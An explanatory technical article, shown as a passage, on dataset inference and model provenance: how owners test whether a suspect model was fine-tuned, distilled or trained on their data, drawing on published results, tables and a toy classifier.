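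| New photographs | Relative gap left | Examples the owner must reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 2,400 |
| 50,000 | 71% | 4,800 |
| 150,000 | 50% | 9,600 |
| 450,000 | 32% | 24,000 |

This calculation is only an illustration, and real networks can forget much faster. The toy classifier adds what it learns from new data to what it learned before, whereas a network may overwrite the weights that stored its earlier learning. Once the owner's photographs are no longer in the training data, there are no examples to correct that loss.

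Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). If the toy classifier's weights shrank by one part in 50,000 with each new photograph, an old photograph's contribution would fall to 37% of its size after 50,000 new ones and to 5% after 150,000. The random variation would hardly grow, so the relative gap would fall almost exponentially.

### The fine-tuning experiments of 2021

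Maini and colleagues gave the rival the owner's complete model but none of its training data. The rival fine-tuned all the layers for five passes over public images that the owner's model had labeled. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it used 500,000 small web images chosen for their similarity to CIFAR-10. For SVHN, it used 50,000 of the "extra" house-number images. The table gives the Blind Walk results (distances measured with random noise) for ten examples.

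| Dataset | Δμ, owner's model | Δμ, fine-tuned copy | p-value, fine-tuned copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.82 | 1.84 | 10⁻²⁷ |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.97 | 1.42 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SVHN | 0.95 | 0.58 | 10⁻⁴ |

After fine-tuning, the copy showed no measurable loss of the effect on CIFAR-10 and kept 72% of it on CIFAR-100 and 61% on SVHN. This resistance to fine-tuning was one of the main arguments for using the method instead of watermarks.

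The CIFAR-10 figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the honest rival's model in Szyller's tests also had an effect size of 1.14 on that dataset. Whatever caused that false signal may well survive fine-tuning too. The CIFAR-100 result is better evidence that the trace itself survived, since the honest rival's model had an effect size of only 0.32.

The fine-tuning was also mild. The new images resembled the old ones, the task stayed the same and the owner's model supplied the labels, so little in the training would have changed the copy's decisions.

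In the toy classifier, the source of the labels can greatly affect how much fine-tuning reduces the relative gap. Suppose the rival fine-tunes the copy on 50,000 pictures labelled by the owner's model. If the pictures show neither cracks nor corrosion, only the noise weights determine those labels, and training on them pushes the copy's noise weights further in the direction they already had. The gap and the variation between photographs both grow about sevenfold, so the relative gap falls by only about 1%. With 50,000 correctly labelled photographs, it would fall by 29%.

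A rival might hire engineers to label photographs of gearboxes, then train a stolen copy on them for weeks. Maini and colleagues concede that dataset inference is less likely to succeed if a thief fine-tunes the copy on a different dataset to hide the theft. They consider this acceptable because the thief has to pay for the extra training and risks losing accuracy. But these drawbacks protect the owner only if the thief wants to keep the model's original abilities. A rival who mainly wants a good starting point for a different task may not mind losing them.

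### Later training in larger models

In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested modified copies of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The owner sets aside part of its training data as evidence, then adds noise to these images and measures how accurately the suspect model restores them. This requires access to the model's internals.

On a model trained on CIFAR-10, this score ranked a random training image as more familiar than a random unseen one 98.2% of the time. The figure was at least 98.1% after two kinds of fine-tuning and at least 97.6% after random changes to the weights.

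However, each fine-tuning run lasted only 500 steps. When the researchers trained a new model for 100,000 steps on images generated by the stolen one, the detection rate was 49.2%, no better than chance. They also fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, a much larger image generator, in twelve ways. They quote only one detection rate for this group, 61.4%. This may be a mistake, because it is identical to the rate in their table for the CIFAR-10 model with slight weight noise.

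This method sets its cut-off for "familiar" using the owner's model, so an unrelated model that restores all images unusually well might be mistaken for a copy. The method's second check would not prevent this error because it compares public models with the owner's model, not with the suspect.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured dilution directly in language models. They inserted randomly chosen book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) memorised the insertions better than models trained on 500 billion tokens with the same insertions. This agrees with the toy classifier, where more training data makes each example's trace harder to see.

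Wei and colleagues inserted the texts at different stages of training in six more models. They found that texts inserted early left weaker traces, because a model can forget texts that do not appear again in training. The toy classifier does not show this effect because its weights are a sum, which does not depend on order.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, based a test on this kind of forgetting. The owner shuffles its training texts and records the order, then checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to texts from later in training. Because the order is random, the probabilities from a model with no connection to the owner's training run cannot systematically follow it, so the test needs no comparison set.

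The researchers applied the test to more than 40 models that other developers had derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Some developers had fine-tuned on example answers, some had trained on people's preferences between answers, and some had averaged the weights of several fine-tuned copies. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

The toy classifier shows that averaging copies does not necessarily remove the trace of the owner's data. If two copies descend from the same model, both contain the owner's full contribution, so averaging preserves it while partly cancelling what each copy learned later.

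Three of the Pythia derivatives gave p-values above 10⁻⁵. All three had become much worse at predicting the original kind of text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base model. As Maini and colleagues had expected, the trace weakened here along with the ability that made the model worth copying.

The order of a model's first pass through its training data was also still detectable after long further training. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ for one OLMo model that had trained on 544 billion more tokens after that pass, and below 10⁻⁴ for another that had trained on 2.3 trillion more.

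The correlations were small, about 0.001 to 0.1, so the owner needs many texts. The researchers used 100,000 tokens (about 1,600 passages of 64 tokens) for the Pythia derivatives and 5 million tokens for the OLMo derivatives.

This is only indirect evidence for dataset inference. A model that still favours the later texts must have kept some trace of individual texts, but the test is designed to detect descent from a particular training run. It would not detect a new model that a rival trained on the same texts in a different order. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a correlation close to zero for a Pythia model trained separately on nearly the same texts.

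### Robust copies

The margin test can also fail when the rival trains directly on the owner's data. Szyller showed this with adversarial training, which developers normally use to protect models against attack by teaching them to resist small, misleading changes to their inputs. The table compares an ordinary network with a robust one of the same design trained on the same images, using ten examples and averaging over five runs.

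| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Δμ | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92% | 1.59 | 10⁻²¹ |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 86% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 73% | 1.58 | 10⁻³¹ |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 60% | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The test flagged neither robust network, although both were trained on every image in the suspect set. On CIFAR-10, the robust network's effect size was about a tenth of the honest rival's in the split experiment, so an owner relying on these numbers would have accused the rival but not the robust network.

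Making the model robust lowered its accuracy by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. A company selling fault detection might not accept such a loss. But Szyller points to newer adversarial training methods that lose less accuracy, and suggests that the rival might recover some of the loss with more data.

Szyller attributes this to adversarial training regularising the decision boundary, which makes it smoother and less dependent on individual training images. A robust network must keep its prediction stable around every training image, and much of this stability carries over to unseen images. The margins are then alike on both sets, so the test has no difference to detect.

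Robust networks might also keep the same label for so many steps that the noise walks reach the limit, which would hide any difference beyond it. Szyller tested this by varying the limit from 25 steps to 200. The effect size stayed between 0.09 and 0.14 on both datasets and no p-value fell below 0.08, so the step limit was not the main problem.

The confidence regressor may also have contributed. It was trained on margins from the owner's ordinary network, so it may give nearly the same score to all the larger margins of a robust one. The owner could check this by adversarially training a second network on its own data and fitting the regressor to that network's margins. If the regressor then separated the two sets on the rival's network, that would show that the rival's margins still contained the trace.

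These experiments used only Blind Walk, so they do not show whether MinGD, which searches for the nearest boundary, would also fail. They also do not cover a rival who keeps the stolen network itself, because Szyller trained the robust networks from scratch.

### Erased traces and missed traces

When a test fails on a copy, training may have erased the trace of the dataset, or the trace may remain in a form that the test misses. The failure alone doesn't show which happened. If a different measurement finds the trace, then the first test missed it, but no number of failures proves that the trace is gone.

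Dataset inference may be missing a trace of the training data that remains in the robust networks. Szyller notes that some membership attacks work better on adversarially trained networks that overfit, and suggests that dataset inference might borrow from them. For example, testing whether the network resists deliberate alterations to an image could reveal a difference between training images and others that random noise does not. This would work only if adversarial training had left something specific to the training images in the network.

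Differential privacy comes closest to a guarantee of erasure. It limits how much any one training example can affect the result, usually by adding noise during training. Including or omitting an example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For k examples together, the limit is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is only about 1.1 for one example but almost 150 for 50 examples, so a test on the whole set may still work.

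Maini and colleagues conjecture that privacy settings strong enough to protect single examples would probably not prevent dataset inference. The privacy guarantee also covers only the data used in training with those settings. If a rival uses them to fine-tune a stolen model on new photographs, the guarantee covers the new photographs but not the owner's.

Language models give a clearer example of a trace that one kind of measurement misses. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions from six benchmarks and kept the other half for comparison. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the correct ones.

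Before the reinforcement learning, a simple score based on the model's error ranked a random training question as more familiar than a random unseen one 75% of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 61%. With more steps, it fell further, until this score and similar ones performed close to chance.

Reinforcement learning hid the signal of contamination more thoroughly than it removed the benefit of having seen the questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 8.8 percentage points higher on the benchmarks than a model that had never seen them. After both models had received the same reinforcement learning on other questions, it still scored 5.0 points higher.

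Four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the signal, so the amount of further training was not the cause either. Wang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to clipping, a common rule in reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. The same reinforcement learning lowered the detection figure by 14 points with clipping but only 2 points without it.

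They argue that clipping reduces the influence of unusual successful answers, which are more common for unseen questions, so the model learns mainly from its typical successful answers. Its confidence then rises more on the unseen questions than on the training questions, where it was already high. As in Szyller's robust networks, the two sets become harder to tell apart because the model's results on unseen examples move closer to its results on training examples.

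These figures are for single questions, and a dataset owner who pools many could still detect the difference for a while. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, 75% corresponds to a gap of nearly one standard deviation, and a test at the 5% level would detect it half the time with about six questions from each set. At 61% the test would need about 33 from each set, and at 52% about 1,100, which is more than many benchmarks contain.

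An owner with access to the model's internals may also be able to look for membership information there. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, separately measured how much membership information a language model's internal representations contain and how much of it the model's outputs expose. They found that membership affected both with supervised fine-tuning, but mainly affected what the outputs exposed with the methods based on reinforcement learning.

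Dai and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour can change without a matching rise in probability-based membership signals. They traced the membership effect to the model's intermediate layers, which a customer who sees only the model's answers cannot examine.

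## Copies made by distillation

In distillation, the rival uses the machine-parts company's model (the teacher) to produce answers, then trains a new model (the student) on them. The student starts from fresh weights, so unless the rival also has the photographs, any trace of them must reach the student through the teacher's answers.

### What reaches the student

Maini and colleagues tested four kinds of student. The first learned from the owner's data, but with the teacher's scores in place of the recorded labels. A rival with the stolen photographs might do this to make its model behave less like one trained on them in the ordinary way. The second and third learned from the public images used in the fine-tuning experiments. One received the teacher's score for every label, and the other received only the teacher's top label.

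The fourth student was trained only on synthetic images. A generator produced images on which the student's outputs differed as much as possible from the teacher's, and the student then learned to match the teacher's outputs on them. Maini and colleagues designed this case as an attack on their own test and assumed that the rival had complete access to the teacher.

The table gives effect sizes from Blind Walk with ten examples, with p-values in brackets.

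| What the student learned from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's data, teacher's scores | 0.78 (10⁻⁵) | 1.10 (10⁻⁵) | 0.54 (10⁻³) |
| Other images, teacher's scores | 1.05 (10⁻⁴) | 0.18 (10⁻¹) | 0.52 (10⁻²) |
| Other images, labels only | 1.01 (10⁻⁴) | 0.11 (10⁻¹) | 0.51 (10⁻³) |
| Synthetic images | 0.41 (10⁻²) | 0.41 (10⁻²) | 0.51 (10⁻³) |

On CIFAR-100, the test missed both students that learned from other images. For the one trained on scores, the owner had to reveal about 40 examples to reach the 1% level with Blind Walk, or 20 with MinGD. The test may have failed because the images were selected to resemble CIFAR-10, so they probably revealed much less about how the teacher classifies the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100.

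On SVHN, Maini and colleagues also trained a student on the teacher's outputs for random noise. The student still classified 90.2% of the test digits correctly, and dataset inference gave an effect size of 0.48 and a p-value of about 10⁻². On the two CIFAR datasets, random noise did not produce a student worth testing.

### Whether the signal comes from copying

On CIFAR-10, the student trained on the owner's images had a smaller effect size than the two trained without them. If the test measured only the trace of those images, the order should be reversed.

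The students that learned from other images also scored below Szyller's honest rivals, which scored 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to attribute those students' scores to the owner's images. The evidence is clearer for the student that learned from the owner's data on CIFAR-100, whose effect size of 1.10 is more than three times the honest rival's.

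The best evidence for an indirect trace comes from SVHN. In the experiment on partly copied data, a model trained only on SVHN's "extra" images with their original labels had an effect size of −0.17. Students trained on "extra" images with the teacher's labels or scores had effect sizes of about 0.5. The main difference between these models seems to be whether the teacher supplied the labels or scores, but they may also have differed in design and in the number of training images. The p-values were also only 10⁻² to 10⁻³, which leaves little margin for the upward correction that a harmonic mean of p-values needs.

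### Inheritance in the toy classifier

The toy classifier shows how a teacher's answers can depend on photographs that the student never sees. Suppose first that the teacher returns its raw score, f(x), for each fresh photograph. The score is a weighted sum, so each score gives the student an equation in the teacher's weights. With D = 900, the unknowns are the 900 noise weights and the strength of the signal, 901 in total. A student that fits 901 scored photographs exactly therefore recovers the teacher's noise weights, and with them the whole gap between the owner's photographs and fresh ones.

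Labels carry less of the trace left by the teacher's training data. When the teacher labels a new photograph correctly, the student mostly learns what it would have learned from any correctly labelled photograph. The trace passes to the student only when the teacher's noise weights outweigh the signal and change the label. For example, a teacher that associates bright workbenches with cracks will label some brightly lit corrosion "crack", and a student trained on these labels learns the same association.

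Let c = m‖u‖² be the average margin of a fresh photograph and τ = σ²√(mD) the spread that the noise causes. The teacher's error rate is then 1 − Φ(c/τ). If a student makes one pass through n fresh photographs with the teacher's labels, its expected gap is

(n/m) · 2τ · φ(c/τ)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The factor φ(c/τ) measures how many photographs lie close enough to the teacher's boundary for a little noise to change their labels. It shrinks rapidly as the teacher becomes more accurate.

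The table applies the formula to the usual example, with σ² = 1 and n = m = 50,000. It only illustrates the mechanism, since real networks are not linear. The last two columns account for the larger spread of the student's own margins.

| Teacher's error rate | Labels the noise changes | Inherited gap | Gap in standard deviations, all 50,000 examples | Examples needed to catch 99% of copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
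| 5% | 2,500 | 1,384 | 17.8 | 3,400 |
| 1% | 500 | 358 | 7.8 | 17,600 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 45 | 1.1 | 957,000 |
| Direct training on the owner's data | – | 900 | 21.2 | 2,400 |

The test works almost as well on the student as on a model trained directly on the photographs if the teacher errs 5% of the time. The student's raw gap is even larger, but its margins also vary more. If the teacher errs only once in a thousand photographs, the owner would need far more examples than it has. Copies are therefore harder to detect when the owner's model is more accurate. More queries by the rival partly offset this, and with 500,000 labels, the gap for the more accurate teacher's student rises from 1.1 to 3.3 standard deviations.

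As with fine-tuning, pictures that show neither cracks nor corrosion pass on about 99% of the relative gap. On CIFAR-10, synthetic images gave the weakest result of the four, although by this reasoning they should carry the trace especially well. A linear classifier uses the same weights for every input, but a deep network may treat meaningless images quite differently from photographs, so imitating it on meaningless images need not reproduce its margins on photographs.

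The 2021 results also do not show the advantage of scores over labels. Students trained on scores and students trained on labels had nearly equal effect sizes on all three datasets. The large number of queries could explain this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but another possible explanation is that the signal had little to do with the owner's images.

### What real students inherit

Before 2023, several researchers had proposed distillation as a way to protect privacy, reasoning that the student is never trained directly on the sensitive data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested this protection with membership inference. They removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 and used separate images to train the teacher and the student. They then trained many teachers, some with a given image and some without, distilled each into a student, and learned how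 the image's presence changed the students' answers.

Membership became harder to detect on average, but some of the teacher's images remained almost as exposed as before. One showed a red parrot. Using the answers to just ten of the student's training images, the attack correctly determined 73% of the time whether the teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others showed different things in similar reds, and training on the parrot had made the teacher score them as slightly bird-like.

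This is the same mechanism as in the toy classifier, but in a real network. A poor comparison set cannot explain the effect, because the comparison is between teachers trained with and without the same image. Restoring the near-duplicates made the leak worse, which supports the idea that the rival's choice of images matters. CIFAR-10 and the 500,000 queries in the 2021 experiments came from the same large collection of web images, so some of those queries may have closely resembled the owner's images.

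Jagielski and colleagues found that their attack worked better on the student than on the teacher's recorded answers, even though the student cannot contain more information about the owner's data than those answers do. Training seems to have combined evidence scattered across the answers into a form that is easier for the attack to use.

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) isolated the role of scores by training teachers on data with no general pattern, so that they could only memorise the examples. In one experiment, a teacher memorised a set of points, each randomly assigned one of three labels. A student trained on 60% of the points with the teacher's scores gave the memorised label for about half of the other 40%, which it had never seen. A student given only labels, without scores, was right about 30% of the time, close to chance.

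The same happened with a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training the teacher after it had memorised its examples but before it had learned the rule. Given enough of the teacher's scores, the student reconstructed the teacher, including the examples it had memorised. The student got every example from the teacher's training set that had been withheld from it right, but did no better than the teacher on sums that neither had seen.

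Bare labels leaked nothing here, which is consistent with the calculation above. The teacher had memorised every point it labelled, so its labels were the original ones, with no mistakes of its own. A rival who queries the teacher with new pictures also receives the teacher's mistakes.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied distilled image generators in *Membership Inference Attack Should Move On to Distributional Statistics*. For each of three image collections, they trained a teacher on half the images, then trained students only on images the teacher had generated. Tests on single images worked on the teachers but did little better than chance on the students. The researchers then tested whether a whole set of candidate images was closer to a student's output than images known not to be in the teacher's training data. This test was correct 98% of the time with sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images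 and 89% of the time with sets of 1,000. It was still correct 92% of the time when only 30% of the candidate images had been in the teacher's training data.

### Distilled language models

A student language model can also reveal which texts its teacher was trained on. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 11,000 instructions and answers equally between teachers and students, and checked that the halves did not overlap. Across the six distillation methods they compared, the best attack on the student ranked a random text from the teacher's half above a random unseen text between 64% and 83% of the time.

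Zhang and colleagues judged texts one at a time, but their results can be used to estimate how a pooled test would do. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a test at the 5% level would succeed half the time with about 21 texts from each set when the attack reaches 64%, and with only three when it reaches 83%. But these teachers had learned 5,500 examples very thoroughly, and several attacks reached more than 97% on the largest GPT-2 model. A teacher that saw each text once among billions would have much less to pass on.

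Exact recall fades faster. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web texts, then trained two smaller models on the same texts. The model that learned directly from the texts could recite 0.17% of them, while the student, which learned from the teacher's probabilities, could recite only 0.07%. The teacher could recite 1,955 texts that the directly trained model could not, and the student could recite 18 of these. Another student, trained on text that the teacher had written, could recite 50 of them.

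To explain the drop, Borkar and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes a small model to give the recorded word a high probability even when it has not learned the patterns in the text. A student that copies probabilities may instead spread its probability over several words. This could also be why, in the 2021 experiments, students that learned from the owner's data had smaller effect sizes than models of other designs trained on it directly (0.78 against 1.40 on CIFAR-10, for example).

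Recitation can even decrease while membership becomes easier to detect. Many distillation methods divide the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, which reveals more about how the teacher scores the less likely answers. Borkar and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced recitation. Jagielski and colleagues found that membership was about four times harder to detect at a temperature of 0.1 than at 4 when they allowed one false alarm in a thousand. So a student that cannot recite any of the owner's texts may still carry a statistical trace of them.

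The text used for a test can also affect what it detects. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied distillation in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher with access to private records corrects them word by word. The student's error on fixed reference answers often revealed little about which records the teacher had used, but the student's own new answers revealed more.

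### Whether a student was "trained on" the data

If the rival's student was trained only on other images, it is debatable whether the rival trained on the company's photographs. The 2021 paper's two definitions differ on this. The first concerns the owner's "private knowledge" and is broad enough to include a student, but Maini and colleagues concede that nobody can define private knowledge concretely. The second describes a copy as a classifier "trained on the victim's private dataset". Read literally, that excludes a student trained on other images, although Maini and colleagues count such a student as stolen.

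One argument for including students is that if the company had trained its model on different photographs, the model's answers would have differed, and so would a student trained on those answers. Li, Ye and colleagues add that if students were excluded, a firm that had promised not to use certain data could train a private teacher on it and sell only the student.

But making a difference is a weak criterion. Language models now write a good deal of the text on the web, so many new models learn a little from older ones and, indirectly, from the older models' training data. If every such influence counted as training, nearly every model would count as trained on nearly every earlier dataset. A student may also have learned only what any good teacher would have taught it, such as what a crack looks like, which can be learned from sources other than the company's photographs.

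Dataset inference can avoid part of this dispute, because a model that learned only what cracks look like should not test positive. A positive result from a fair comparison supports the claim that the student carries information from this particular dataset. It does not show that the rival handled the data, or even knew about it. The rival might have bought labelled photographs from a supplier who had quietly used the company's service to label them.

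### Testing for the teacher

The company may care more about whether the rival copied its model than about its photographs. A test for the photographs may not settle that question when several models share the same training data. Suppose the company and another firm both license the same photographs, and the rival distils the other firm's model with permission. A test for the photographs could then give a positive result for the rival's model, although the rival never used the company's model. The table shows what ideal tests would find.

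| Origin of the rival's model | Test for the photographs | Test for the company's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained directly on the photographs | Positive | Negative |
| Student of the company's model | Positive, if the trace survives | Positive |
| Student of another model trained on the photographs | Positive, if the trace survives | Negative |
| Independent data and no teacher | Negative | Negative |

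Since 2025, researchers have developed tests to identify the teacher a student was distilled from. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) generate artificial images from the student's weights, send them to several candidate teachers and pick the one whose outputs are closest to the student's. The method needs no training data or comparison set. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the candidates were four networks of different designs that had all learned from CIFAR-10, so a test for the data could not have told them apart. Because the method always picks a candidate, the company would also have to set a cut-off to clear a student with no teacher on the list.

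Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, look for similar habits inside language models. Some models divide their work among many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. The researchers found that a student's pattern of choices resembles its teacher's. If a model has no experts, or its experts can't be observed, they train a stand-in with experts to imitate it. Using stand-ins for both DeepSeek-R1 and its possible students, they correctly identified the real student in each of nine pairs. A real dispute is harder, because there is usually only one suspected model, and it may not be a copy.

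*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) shows that a model trained only on a teacher model's answers can pick up the teacher's fingerprint. A Llama-2 model learned from another model's choices on 2,472 multiple-choice questions, and its detection score (50% is chance) rose from 31% before this training to 88% afterwards.

The test most similar to dataset inference is by Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*. They had a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B, write out its reasoning for 500 questions. They trained 50 small Llama models on this reasoning and another 50 on reference answers alone. To test a suspect model, they measured how well it predicted the teacher's reasoning and compared the result with both groups. Scores on a single question separated the groups poorly (64% to 67%, where 50% is chance), but scores summed over all 500 questions separated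 them perfectly.

In dataset inference, the p-value reflects chance in which examples the owner picked. Chen and Du's p-value instead reflects how much independent models vary, because they count how many of these models match the teacher at least as well as the suspect does. That is closer to what an accused company would want a court to know. But their test needs many models, because 50 independent models cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%, and reaching 0.1% would take 999.

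The independent models in these experiments are a narrow sample of legitimate rivals, though, because none of them learned to reason from a different teacher. A rival that had legitimately distilled another model might predict Qwen's reasoning better than models trained on reference answers do, simply because it had learned to write reasoning. The experiments do not rule out a false accusation against such a rival. They do show that the test has some resistance to paraphrasing. When the student learned from a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, its score fell between the two groups, but the test still flagged it at the 5% level.

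Chen and Du assume that the company has logs of the rival's queries and that the student trained on them. With such logs, the company could also run dataset inference using the queries as the suspect set instead of its photographs. The student learned from the queries directly, so they should leave a stronger trace. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested single questions. Distilled models wrote their answers with more certainty when they had trained on the question, and the best result ranked a training question above an unseen one 92% of the time. Such a test would connect the rival's model to the logged questions, but if those questions were also available elsewhere, the company would still have to show that the answers used in training were its own.

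## What replaces the margin in encoders, language models and image generators

Only a classifier has a prediction margin. A chatbot or image generator that the machine-parts company suspects of learning from its data doesn't output a label such as "crack" that added noise could flip, so there is no decision boundary to measure a distance from. A language model chooses each word from a fixed list, but a whole text has no single correct label, and an owner who can only send queries can't make tiny random changes to a text as it can to a picture.

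The measurement changes from one kind of model to another, but the rest of the method mostly stays the same. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak et al., 2026) describes a template that the newer versions share. The owner measures signs of membership for every example in the suspect set and the comparison set, combines them into scores, and runs a statistical test on the difference between the two sets.

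### Encoders

An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, that summarises the input's content. Developers often train encoders on unlabelled data, for example by teaching a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. Customers then build their own models on the representations. A rival can copy an encoder by distillation, which means training another model to reproduce the encoder's representations.

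*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to encoders by using the distribution of their representations. Self-supervised encoders overfit less than classifiers, and neither their loss nor the distances between their representations separated training data from test data well enough.

An arbitrator divides the owner's training images into two parts and passes the first part through the suspect encoder. The arbitrator then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the resulting representations, which describes them as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and assigns a likelihood to any representation. The arbitrator passes the second part and the comparison images through the same encoder and calculates their likelihoods. The second part should fit the clusters better than the comparison images do if the encoder learned from the owner's images,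 and equally well if it did not.

The arbitrator fits a new mixture for each suspect encoder, whereas the confidence regressor of 2021 learned only from the owner's model. A rival can try to disguise a stolen encoder by shuffling the numbers in each representation, padding them with zeros or rescaling them, but the same change affects all the images, and the new mixture is fitted to the altered representations. Stolen encoders disguised in these ways still gave p-values between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻².

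The table gives the p-values for undisguised encoders. Dziedzic and colleagues made four stolen copies of each owner's encoder, using queries from a different image collection for each copy.

| Encoder tested | Owner's data: CIFAR-10 | Owner's data: SVHN | Owner's data: ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's own | 6 × 10⁻⁸² | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Stolen copies | 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.04 | 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
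| Independent encoders | 0.30 and 0.37 | 0.48 and 0.62 | 0.08 and 0.54 |

The test gave results significant at the 5% level for all twelve copies and at the 1% level for ten, but the effect was small. The paper's "effect sizes" appear to be t-statistics, since the largest roughly match their p-values. If the CIFAR-10 test used all 25,000 remaining training images and all 10,000 test images, the gap between the two sets was about 22% of the variation between images for the owner's encoder and only 4% to 6% for the copies. At 4%, an owner would need more than 3,000 images from each set to get a result significant at the 5% level half the time.

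The test often missed copies made with few queries. When a rival copied the ImageNet encoder using ImageNet pictures, the p-value was 0.99 after 5,000 queries, 0.11 after 30,000 and 0.004 after 40,000. With CIFAR-10 pictures, the p-value was erratic, going from about 10⁻²⁰ after 10,000 queries to 0.09 after 30,000, so a single p-value from this test may not be reliable.

The independent encoders also provide some evidence against one possible cause of Szyller's false positives, that CIFAR-10's test images differ from its training images. Neither encoder showed such a difference, despite the large number of images. However, a difference that would affect a classifier may not have shown up in the encoders, and the 2021 code may have prepared the two sets differently.

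Dziedzic and colleagues say that SVHN's original training and test images are not exchangeable, so they merged the two sets and split them again at random. The 2021 results on SVHN may therefore be biased. But such a bias would not easily explain why students of the owner's model scored higher than an independent model on the same dataset.

### Scores for a text

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text of N tokens is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

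L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the machine-parts company also publishes a written report on each damaged part. A model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.6 to the five tokens of a phrase from one report. The loss is 1.46. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 4.3 here.

Training on the report should lower its loss, but a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. The Min-K% score therefore averages the loss over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. With K = 40, these are the two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.25, and the score is 3.0. If the less likely token is a part number, and training on the report raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.2, the ordinary loss falls by 0.6 and the Min-K% score by 1.5.

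Another correction for easy text is the zlib ratio, which divides the model's perplexity by the text's size in bits after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program. A repetitive list of parts has a low perplexity in almost any model, but it also compresses to very few bits, so its ratio need not be low. A low ratio suggests that the model predicts the text better than the text's simplicity would explain.

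In their 2024 paper, Maini and colleagues combined 52 such scores, many of them overlapping. Some compare the text with a copy containing typing errors, synonyms or deleted words, on the theory that a model assigns a higher probability to the exact version it was trained on. Others compare the suspect model with a reference model trained without general web text.

The test used many scores because no single score worked on every kind of text. One group of scores, based on altered copies of the text, ranked a random training text as more familiar than a random unseen one 70% of the time for philosophy papers (chance is 50%), but only 32% of the time for medical abstracts.

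### The four stages for a language model

To make a claim, the company gives an arbiter its published reports as the suspect set and unpublished ones as the comparison set. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use rejected drafts for comparison. The arbiter has to check that the two sets are exchangeable and that the comparison set has stayed private. The arbiter then divides each set into halves, A and B.

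Next, the arbiter runs the A halves through the suspect model and calculates the 52 scores for each text. This requires the model's loss or token probabilities, which many services do not provide, so the company may need a court's help.

The arbiter then puts the scores on a common scale and deals with extreme values. Next, it fits a linear regression to the A halves, labelling every suspect text 0 and every comparison text 1. The regression gives each score a weight, so that the weighted sum separates the two sets as well as possible.

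Finally, the arbiter applies these weights to the B halves, which the regression has not used, and runs a t-test on the resulting sums. Texts that the model trained on should have lower sums. The arbiter repeats the procedure with ten random divisions into halves and combines the p-values by the rule described earlier, under which the claim fails if any one division gives an unconvincing p-value.

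### Results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues took their 20 collections of text from the Pile, a public dataset that includes patents, chat logs and scientific papers, and tested Pythia models trained on it.

1,000 examples were enough to detect training on all 20 subsets at the 0.1 level. For the largest Pythia model, the combined p-value was below 0.001 on 19 of them and 0.01 on PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers. The researchers used another 1,000 examples to fit the regression, so a real owner would need enough text for both.

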